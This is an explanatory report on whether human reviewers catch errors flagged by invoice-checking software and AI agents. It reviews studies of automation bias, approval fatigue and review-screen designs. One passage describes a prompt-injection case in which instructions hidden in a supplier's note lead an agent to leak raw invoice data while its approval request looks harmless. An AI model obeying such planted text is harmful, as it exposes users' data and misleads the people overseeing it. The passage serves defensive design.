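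Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?*. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated it with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. In both, the analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the score was added, and finally an explanation of it. The explanation listed the six details that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

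| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, fraud caught and average time in Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, fraud caught and average time in Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62%, 36%, 60 seconds | 77%, 49%, 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51%, 25%, 45 seconds | 82%, 49%, 51 seconds |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60%, 26–31%, 43–50 seconds | 81–83%, 38–41%, 58–67 seconds |

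The ranges cover three methods of generating explanations.

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in one and raised it in the other. Jesus and colleagues picked the transactions so that half were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues, in the later experiment, kept the real rate of 15%. Analysts who are used to approving most payments will miss a lot of fraud if the rate jumps to half. Amarasinghe and colleagues also let analysts pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

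The later experiment is the better guide to ordinary reviewing, but its accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Because 15% of the payments were fraudulent, approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The analysts were useful because they caught about half of the fraud when they had the score, though they also refused some honest customers.

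#### Why better accuracy didn't save money

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They gave the two kinds of mistake different weights. Under their assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, because the shop loses the goods, pays a fee and attracts more fraud. Refusing an honest $100 payment costs $80:

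$100 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) = $80

The 0.5 is the chance of losing the sale, the 0.1 is the chance of losing the customer for good, and the 3 is that customer's expected future spending as a multiple of this purchase.

By this measure, mistakes cost 9.5% of possible revenue when the analysts had only the data and 8.9% when they also had the score, a difference that could easily be chance. The score helped them approve more honest payments but didn't help them catch more fraud, and rejecting an honest payment costs less than missing a fraudulent one.

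An accounts payable office could weigh its own reviewers' mistakes in the same way. The weights would differ because a supplier, unlike someone who steals goods, may return a duplicate payment. The calculation would still show whether a new score helps reviewers catch duplicates or only helps them approve valid bills faster.

#### Explanations that add confidence

Explanations slowed the analysts in the later experiment without improving their decisions. Analysts caught about 10 percentage points less of the fraud with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each condition had only about 75 frauds (15% of 500 transactions).

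The analysts did feel more confident. They were certain of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with explanations. The researchers also tried explanations made of random or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts rated these poorly but performed about as well with them as with the real explanations.

This is a warning for companies that rely on an agent's written note to help the reviewer. A note can make Ortiz more confident without improving the decision. However, a note such as "same 100 seals, and only one delivery on record" is much more useful than a list of the details that influenced the flag, because Ortiz can check it against the warehouse records. The analysts asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted information was accurate.

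Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also went through the stages in a fixed order, so some of the extra speed may have come from practice. Feedzai sells this kind of software, so the disappointing results for explanations are more believable than a success would have been.

### Managers who check drafts

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes each to look for planted errors in up to five documents. Finance managers checked budgets, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. They report the experiment in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary working paper from Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute.

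The researchers gave everyone in each field the same documents but varied the stated author. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, others that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on their team, and others that it was Alex, a human employee.

Managers in the AI-tool group caught about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the things they marked as errors weren't on the researchers' list. Managers who believed a human had written the drafts did about equally well, so the misses don't show automation bias. The time limit probably contributed to the misses. Finding an unknown error in a budget is also harder than comparing two bills the software has already paired.

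The "AI employee" label made no clear difference overall, but it affected managers whose own companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers made up 23% of the 1,261 in the survey behind the experiment. Among them, the label reduced the share of errors caught from 37% to about 30%. It also increased the share who asked for another reviewer, even at a cost to themselves, from 50% to about 72%. With the label, they assigned themselves 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI system 8 points more.

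BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the drop as 18% fewer errors found, while the working paper gives 16%. The 16% is a drop in a score that combines precision and recall, which may explain the difference. Both figures come from a small group. If 23% of the managers whose work was scored had AI agents on their charts, only about 55 of those managers saw each version of the label.

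The finding matters for accounts payable because companies give invoice agents names and job titles. The working paper's example of an AI employee is an imaginary accounts payable agent that matches invoices and drafts approval memos. A reviewer who thinks of such an agent as a colleague with its own duties may feel less responsible for the payment, although only the reviewer can answer for it.

### People who approve an agent's requests

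Some of the largest published figures on approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. By comparison, the company reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are longer and less frequent than permission requests, and users presumably have opinions about them, so the same people can be much more critical when the question seems worth their attention.

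Many users also avoid the requests. In 25% of interactive sessions, the agent starts in a mode that skips the permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about commands. The equivalent in accounts payable would be a reviewer who tires of false flags and has IT turn off the rule that produces them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

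Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces the requests with an automated check, so it benefits if people score poorly. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a company's employees, because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so people could do much better than this and still miss many of them.

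The task is more like approving an ordinary, unflagged invoice than reviewing a flag, because the dangerous request looked like all the others and the tester had no warning. With a duplicate flag, Ortiz at least knows what might be wrong.

### Trusting silence

The classic experiment on automation bias also suggests that an alert system can make people worse at noticing what it misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that announced most of the events that required a response, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time.

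The aid also sometimes gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were reliable.

The participants were students using a simulator, not accountants, and watching gauges in real time gives people less chance to reconsider than reading an invoice does. But the experiment compared people with and without an aid, and research on invoice agents lacks that comparison. A clerk who used to look for duplicates may stop once the agent takes over. The company could then miss some duplicates that the clerk would have caught, even if the agent catches many others.

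Li's review describes a similar danger for auditors. Because data tools can examine all of a company's records instead of a sample, auditors may assume the results are complete and stop looking for further evidence. Li presents this as a question for future research, so we don't know how often it happens. An invoice agent could give reviewers the same impression by reporting that it has screened every bill.

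### Missing what is rare

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, much like a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always no and stopped searching sooner.

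Auditors in the study by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues were less willing to follow up a suspicion after false alarms, whereas Wolfe's volunteers failed to see the target. A reviewer with a long list of false flags could have both problems, opening fewer bills and looking less closely at the ones they open.

If an invoice reviewer behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, the number of duplicates missed would depend on how rare real duplicates were among the flags. At Richmond's duplicate rate, the hypothetical software described earlier would flag 18 real duplicates and about 1,000 valid bills. A reviewer who missed 30% of the real duplicates would let about five through.

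That is only a rough guide because, unlike a screener searching a suitcase, an invoice reviewer starts with a suspected pair that the software has already named and can take as long as the queue allows. Some of the misses in Wolfe's task may also have been hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Ortiz can correct an approval only until the payment goes out.

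### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that results like these undermine many rules on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green also argues that the policies make faulty software seem safe, which lets agencies adopt it and leave the blame with the employee who approved the decision.

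Green argues that agencies should have to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm. Under the same rule, a company would have to test whether its accounts payable reviewers catch duplicate invoices before telling its board that a person approves every payment.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

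These were real decisions by experienced staff, so the study is stronger evidence than an experiment with students. The call workers also had their own information about the case, which Anthropic's testers mostly lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so a score that didn't fit would stand out. Choi and Xie's senior accountants probably had a similar advantage, since they could recognise a category that made no sense for a client.

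By that standard, Ortiz is in a fairly good position, because the two bills, the goods receipt and a phone call to Acme all provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. A reviewer who sees only the agent's extracted fields, score and note has nothing independent to check them against, so Green's criticism applies almost in full.

The criticism is also partly about what managers say the review achieves. Suppose reviewers catch only 41% of the duplicates that the software flags, the same share as the managers who checked AI drafts. They would stop about 185 of the 450 flagged duplicates in the invented company. At $4,000 each, that is roughly $740,000 a year, which easily pays for the reviewers. But managers would give the board false assurance if they said the review stops all 450.

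## Which designs make a reviewer more likely to check?

The best-supported design puts the records that show whether a flag is correct on the same screen as the flag. In one experiment, presenting well-organised evidence on the screen cut the share of harmful requests that people approved from 55% to 24%. The experiments on these designs come from related tasks, such as supervising AI agents, reading X-rays and screening baggage. There is little evidence from accounts payable itself beyond vendors' material.

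### Both invoices on one screen

A bare prompt might ask Ortiz to approve or refuse INV-1042 for $4,000. A better screen shows the two Acme bills side by side, field by field, and marks which fields match and which differ. Marking only the differences could mislead Ortiz, because the prefix and the two-day gap make the copy look like a new bill. The goods receipts belong on the same screen because Ortiz needs to know whether Acme delivered one lot of seals or two.

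Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a similar idea on 80 unpaid volunteers, who approved or denied an AI agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Valid requests approved | Median time |
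|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's result | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's original restriction and summarized what the action would do, with links to the supporting events. The reviewer had to judge whether the action was allowed.

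Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was about 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. A company that can make only one improvement should add the records to the screen.

The richer screens took about twice as long as the bare prompt, and the volunteers found them more demanding. For the invented company with 1,445 flags a year, an extra 17 seconds per flag adds about seven hours a year. Real reviewers may also be less alert than these volunteers, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are bad.

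The result fits earlier research on explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A note that only one delivery is on record helps Ortiz if the receipt is right beside it. If Ortiz has to log into the warehouse system to confirm the note, Ortiz is more likely to accept it without checking.

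### Evidence from outside the invoice

A convincing invoice is weak evidence that a bill is genuine, because thieves can forge one with AI. An invoice can also contain text meant to steer the agent that reads it. The agent's extracted fields and note both come from the invoice, so they will probably match it even if it is fraudulent, and comparing them will falsely reassure a reviewer.

Hossain and colleagues give an example close to accounts payable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong. The researchers' screen can reveal the problem because a separate monitor records what the agent did, without using the agent's own account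 of its work.

An invoice screen can follow the same principle by setting each claim beside a record that the bill's sender didn't write.

| Claim on the bill or in the agent's note | Independent record |
|---|---|
| The money should go to this bank account | The account in the supplier record, and when it last changed |
| The goods arrived | The goods receipt that the warehouse entered |
| The price and quantity are right | The purchase order |
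| Nobody has paid this bill before | The ledger and the payment history |

The ERP system should fetch these records directly, not through the agent, because an agent that has misread the bill or followed instructions inside it could leave out a record that contradicts the bill. The screen should also display "no goods receipt found" instead of a blank space, which is easy to overlook.

Internal records can be wrong too. If a thief persuaded someone to change Acme's bank details last week, the forged bill will match the supplier record, so the screen needs to show when the details were last changed and who approved the change. A recent change is a good reason to phone Acme on a number that was on file before the change.

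The evidence may also be incomplete. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 harmful actions in a separate test, and it did worse when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded. So even if the screen shows no contradictions, Ortiz can't be sure the bill is genuine.

Finance executives worry about forged requests. PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 survey of 150 US executives, found that 68% thought AI gave fraudsters the upper hand. Among teams that had at least partly automated their verification, 65% reported stopping at least nine in ten fraud attempts before a loss. That 65% isn't a reliable measure of how well automated checks work, because PYMNTS ran the survey with Bottomline, which sells payment services, and companies can't count the attempts they never noticed.

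### The reviewer's judgement first

Ortiz could also compare the two bills and record an answer before seeing the agent's score and note. This order is meant to make Ortiz think about the bills instead of looking for reasons to agree with the agent.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: answering before seeing the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to see it.

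When the AI was wrong, participants with the ordinary screen chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. Across the three designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so even the better designs left people worse off on those questions than having no advice.

Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the three designs did no better than the ordinary screen (57% against 56%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people also relying less on the AI's correct suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the results don't show that answering first works best. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

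Later tests had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer than the others, which is encouraging for a busy payment office.

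The benefit of having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice seems fragile. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their larger experiment, 260 people judged nine defendants, and the AI was wrong about three. When the testimony pointed to guilt, people who had not yet seen the wrong advice put the probability of guilt at 80 out of 100, compared with 71 for those who had. Once the first group had also seen the advice, 31% of them gave the right verdict in all three cases where the AI was wrong, about the same as the other group's 30%. People gave their assisted verdicts on a coarser scale, which may explain some of the drop.

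*AI Watchdog* reports that three designs of this general type also failed to reduce bias in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Invoice review adds a difficulty because the flag itself is advice. Ortiz knows the software suspects INV-1042 before reading either bill. A company can hide the software's score and note, but it can hide the suspicion only by mixing in pairs of invoices that the software didn't flag.

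The first answer is still worth recording for large invoices, even if Ortiz changes it later. If it conflicts with the agent's conclusion, the case can go to somebody else. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest having an outside auditor or a committee resolve disagreements between the person and the AI.

### A reason instead of a click

One design would require Ortiz to enter the goods receipt number for the second delivery before paying a flagged bill. The ERP system can then check that the receipt exists, belongs to Acme and isn't already matched to invoice 1042. A reviewer who hasn't looked for a second delivery will struggle to fill in this field, but could easily type "ok" in a comment box.

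There seems to be no direct test of whether requiring invoice reviewers to give reasons makes them more careful. Approving and rejecting a flagged invoice should at least take similar effort, or a hurried reviewer will learn to choose whichever is quicker. Celonis tells reviewers to record why a confirmed duplicate happened and how they resolved it, but to dismiss a group of flagged invoices, they only have to mark it "No Duplicate" and "Resolved". The explanations are useful for learning where duplicates come from, but letting a payment through takes less explanation than stopping one.

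The main drawback is that some valid bills, such as those for rent or legal advice, have no delivery receipt, so the form also has to accept a contract number or the name of someone who confirmed the work. Every extra option makes it easier to enter something meaningless. A company could limit this by having a second person look up a few of the references each month.

### Bulk approval and long queues

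A company can exclude flagged invoices from bulk approval, so the reviewer has to open each one. This removes the fastest way of approving without looking, but a reviewer can still click through the invoices one at a time without checking them. Forcing the reviewer to pause before approving may not prevent missed errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that, in an earlier experiment, making people wait before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets.

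The rule can also backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain enough for anyone to judge the action. People who report problems aren't a representative sample of users, but these counts fit the paper's conclusion that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

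So the rule needs an exception for a batch of false flags with one known cause, such as Acme's new invoice format. The reviewer could name the cause and approve the whole batch in one step, after a colleague has checked ten random invoices from it.

A shorter queue should also make a reviewer more likely to check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Its results come from modelling rather than from observing people.

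One way to use that budget is to rank flags by expected loss, which is the chance of a duplicate multiplied by the amount. A $200 bill with a 60% chance of being a duplicate has an expected loss of $120. A $50,000 bill with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $2,500, so it should come first, even though sorting by the software's confidence would put it below the $200 bill.

If there is a daily limit on how many flags a reviewer checks, the company must decide what to do with the invoices ranked below the cut-off. Holding these invoices delays valid bills, but the company will pay some duplicates if it releases them. A thief who worked out the cut-off could keep fraudulent invoices below it, so the reviewer should also get a few flags chosen at random from the bottom of the list.

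Timing may matter too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends scheduling reviews for when people are alert. For the invented company, that could mean reviewing about six flags each morning instead of 29 on the afternoon before the weekly payment run.

### A second approver

A second approver is most useful when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, as with a very large bill or a payment to a new bank account. If two reviewers each miss a quarter of the duplicates, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 6% of duplicates (0.25 × 0.25) will be missed by both.

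Two reviewers' mistakes are probably related, because both see the same screen and may believe the same misleading note. If the second reviewer can also see that the first has approved, they may approve without really checking. It's better to hide the first decision and pay only if both approve. Requiring both approvals increases false refusals. If each reviewer refuses 2% of valid bills, the two together could refuse nearly 4%.

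There is little experimental evidence, and it comes from visual search. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't.

When an invoice shows changed bank details, one reviewer can compare it with the company's records while the other phones the supplier. They are then less likely to make the same mistake than if both looked at the same PDF.

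The rule requiring a second reviewer should apply automatically, because reviewers may not ask for help when they need it. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Software can easily apply the rule based on the invoice amount or a change in bank details. Requiring two people for every flag would probably be too much, because only 12% of the executives in PYMNTS's survey strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments.

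### Sampling invoices without a flag

None of the designs so far helps catch duplicates that the software misses. The company can have someone check a sample of unflagged invoices, but a purely random sample turns up very little.

In the invented company, 98,555 invoices have no flag and 50 of them are duplicates. A random sample of 500 of these invoices would contain none of the 50 duplicates about 78% of the time. Checking a sample of 3,000 would take 200 hours at four minutes per invoice. If that sample contained no duplicates, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 99 missed duplicates. This uses the rule of thumb that, for a sample with no hits, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the sample size.

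Most of the sample should therefore come from places where duplicates are more likely, such as invoice pairs that scored just below the threshold or supplier records that share a bank account. A small random portion is still useful because it can turn up a kind of duplicate nobody thought to look for.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, with the AI flagging between 60% and 100% of detectable errors. Between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 to 27 met it when staff also did ordinary reviews of other cases. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Errors in benefit payments are also much more common than duplicate invoices, so ordinary review finds more of them.

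### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the company places known duplicates in the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. This is the most direct way to find out whether any of the other designs work in a particular office.

Airports have long done something similar. Their software projects an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag, and if the screener spots it, a message explains that it was a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who score too low, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

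The tests may also improve people's performance. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. Half of the added displays contained a T for one group, and all of them did for the other. The benefit seems to come mainly from making Ts feel less rare.

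Testing invoice reviewers with planted duplicates can therefore change how well they catch duplicates. At Richmond's duplicate rate, adding 40 test duplicates to a year's flags from the hypothetical software would raise the share of duplicates in the queue from under 2% to about 5%. If the higher share keeps reviewers alert, their performance could slip when the tests stop, so a few tests every month should work better than one large exercise a year.

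#### What 30 out of 40 means

Suppose the internal audit team places 40 duplicates in the queue over three months and the reviewers stop 30. That is 75%, but a different 40 might have given another result. The standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. The Wilson method, a common way of calculating an interval for a small sample, gives a 95% range of 60% to 86%.

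For the invented company's 450 flagged duplicates, that range means reviewers could be missing about 64 to 181 a year, or roughly $260,000 to $720,000 at $4,000 each. The result is precise enough to rule out the claim that reviewers catch nearly everything, but not to set a budget. Catching 120 out of 160 would narrow the range to 68% to 81%.

The formula for the range also treats each miss as independent of the others. If all ten happened on one Friday, or one reviewer made them all, the 40 invoices provide less information than 40 independent ones would.

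Comparing two designs takes more tests than measuring one. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 test invoices with the old screen and 34 of 40 with the new one, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. To detect an improvement from 75% to 85% reliably, a company would need about 250 test invoices for each screen. Few accounts payable offices could manage that alone, but a vendor could combine results from many customers.

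Test results for individuals are even less certain. If a reviewer catches six of eight test invoices, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 93%, so disciplining them on that basis would be unfair. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), calls for calibration, labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people when testing whether they approve agents' actions out of habit.

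#### Making the tests realistic

If test invoices look odd, reviewers will learn to spot tests instead of duplicates. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images showed a visual fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The airport's 88% may therefore overstate how often screeners would notice a real weapon.

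The company's own past duplicates are the best models for test invoices. The audit team can copy recently paid bills and change them in the ways those duplicates differed from their originals, with a prefix on one, a later date on another, and a second supplier record on a third. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped people find real ones mainly when the two looked alike, so variety matters. A reviewer who gets used to changed prefixes may not get better at noticing duplicate supplier records.

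The score also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos, and experts who checked the ratings caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. A company could get a reassuring score by testing reviewers on easy duplicates.

The experts also noticed many errors without acting on them. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong, not much more than the 17% they revised when it was right. A test duplicate should therefore count as caught only if the reviewer stops the payment, not if they leave a comment expressing doubt.

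The test needs valid invoices too, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 40 duplicates. The audit team could add 40 invoices for genuine-looking repeat orders, each with its own goods receipt, and count how many the reviewer wrongly refuses.

#### Keeping test invoices from being paid

The safest method is to create the test only on the review screen, as airports do. The screen shows a realistic second invoice, but that invoice isn't in the ERP system, so a payment run can't include it. If Ortiz clicks "Approve", the software records the answer, explains that the invoice was a test and removes it.

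Some companies will have to put the test into the ERP system because the reviewer needs to open linked records. A payment hold isn't enough protection, since some systems still let people pay a held invoice manually. The company can add several safeguards:

- The payment software rejects every invoice number on a list that the audit team controls, whichever route the payment takes.
- Neither the reviewers nor the agent can remove a number from that list.
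- Before each payment run, someone confirms that the payment file contains none of the test invoices.
- The team tries one test invoice from start to finish before it begins, and removes each of the others as soon as the reviewer decides.

Whoever creates the test invoices should not be able to release payments. Otherwise, an employee caught submitting a false invoice could claim it was a test. The audit team can prevent this by giving the full list of test invoices to someone outside the payment office before the first one appears.

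Test invoices also have to stay out of the accounts, tax returns and training data. If Ortiz calls Acme about a test invoice that Acme never sent, the supplier may think somebody is impersonating it. To avoid this, the screen can reveal the test when Ortiz selects "Contact supplier" and count the invoice as caught.

### Does extra friction backfire?

All of these designs take time, and a reviewer with a payment run to finish may look for a way around them. Someone might share a password with the second approver, split a bill to stay under a limit, or ask IT to make the duplicate rule less sensitive. The extra time can also make payments late, which leads some suppliers to send another copy of the invoice.

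The evidence supports part of this objection. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the most effective designs, and the file reports show that users switch off prompts that annoy them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems for AI agents, describes a general trade-off between protecting users and not tiring them. Its most promising option is to request approval only for riskier actions, but none of the commercial products it surveyed did this.

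The added work can be fairly small if the company is selective. In the invented company, reviewing 1,445 flags takes about 96 hours a year. The fuller screen adds about 7 hours, a second approver who spends ten minutes on each of the riskiest 5% of flags adds 12, and 80 test invoices at four minutes each add about 5. Together, they increase the work by a quarter, or roughly half an hour a week.

Waiting for a second approver is a bigger problem than the time the check takes. A ten-minute check can hold up a payment for a week if the second approver is on holiday. Each approver needs a deputy, and an invoice that waits too long should go to another person rather than be paid automatically.

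Workarounds are also useful information. If reviewers keep asking for an exception for the same supplier, the rule may be producing false flags and need fixing. They will ask more openly if their manager doesn't judge them only on how quickly they clear the queue. A company can introduce one design at a time and track late payments, manual payments and bills just under the approval limit. If those rise while reviewers catch no more of the test duplicates, the new step is probably doing more harm than good.

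## When should a person make the final decision?

Whether a person should make the final decision on a flagged invoice depends mainly on how often the flags are right and how many real duplicates that person catches. A careless reviewer can cost a company more than software that rejects every flagged invoice.

Nobody seems to have compared the alternatives in a working accounts payable office. The arguments come from a consultant, vendors and rulings on US government payments. The cost figures in the worked example are invented.

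### A person approves every payment

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, made the strictest case for checking everything. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to pay some contractors' monthly bills after checking only the arithmetic and the running total. GAO objected in *Certification of monthly provisional vouchers concerning cost-type contractors* (1974), repeating an earlier ruling that officials shouldn't certify a set of bills knowing that some are wrong, even if they don't know which ones.

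One view is that a person should approve every payment, because approving a payment means vouching for that payment in particular. Someone who has checked one bill in twenty can estimate the error rate but can't vouch for the rest. Approving every payment also lets a person catch duplicates that an invoice agent has missed before they are paid. According to its FAQ, Microsoft's Payables Agent requires a person to approve every draft.

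*Payment Processing* (GAO, 2003) describes a request by the Defense Finance and Accounting Service to sample many bills below $500,000 instead of checking every one, which it expected would save $4.2 million a year. GAO refused, partly because the agency couldn't show how it had chosen the samples behind that estimate. Reviewers had found errors of some kind in 13.4% of the manually processed bills they examined.

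The same case shows the weakness of the position. The rules required a check on every bill above $2,500, or about 55,000 bills a month, but the agency's independent review team examined only about 1,500 of them. Checking all 55,000 at four minutes each would take roughly 3,700 hours a month.

### A person decides the flagged and the large

Claire van der Merwe of Braintree, a South African firm that sells consulting on Microsoft's ERP software, proposes closer human review for some invoices than others in the firm's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026). An invoice prepared by an agent would need a second approval if its value or supplier risk was above a set level, whatever the agent recommended. Small, routine bills from familiar suppliers would get a lighter check. Van der Merwe suggests that people alone make some decisions, such as those on tax treatment or first dealings with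 a new business.

Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells accounts payable software, takes a similar view in PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* (2026). She says routine payments can go through automatically, while those involving large amounts, unusual countries or other exceptions can still go to a person.

The main argument for selective review is that reviewers have limited time and should spend it where they are most likely to change the outcome. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, shows mathematically that if people can review only a fixed number of cases, the lowest-cost policy is to send them those with the largest expected saving. Each extra review then saves no more than the one before. For the invented company in earlier sections, this means reviewing 1,445 flags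 instead of 100,000 invoices, but the 50 duplicates that the software misses would be paid without human review unless they were large.

### The agent decides and people check afterwards

The case for removing approvals is older than AI. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, urged companies to ask why a manager has to sign a purchase request at all, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none of them.

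Hammer's main example is Ford, whose North American accounts payable department employed more than 500 people. Staff spent most of their time on orders, receipts and invoices that didn't match, so Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. A clerk at the receiving dock checked each delivery against a database of orders and sent back anything Ford hadn't ordered. The computer then matched three items, instead of the 14 that staff had matched before, and prepared the cheque. Hammer reports that Ford cut staff by 75% wherever it introduced this process.

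If a company pays based on recorded deliveries instead of invoices, a supplier can't cause a duplicate payment by sending an invoice twice. Someone could still record one delivery twice, though, and the method doesn't cover expenses such as rent or legal advice, which involve no delivery of goods. Ford's computer also followed fixed rules and relied on a person who had seen the goods, so the example supports keeping good records more than it supports trusting an AI agent's judgement.

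Among today's vendors, SAP comes closest to this position. It advertises payment automation that will "eliminate touchpoints" between a payment request and the notice of payment.

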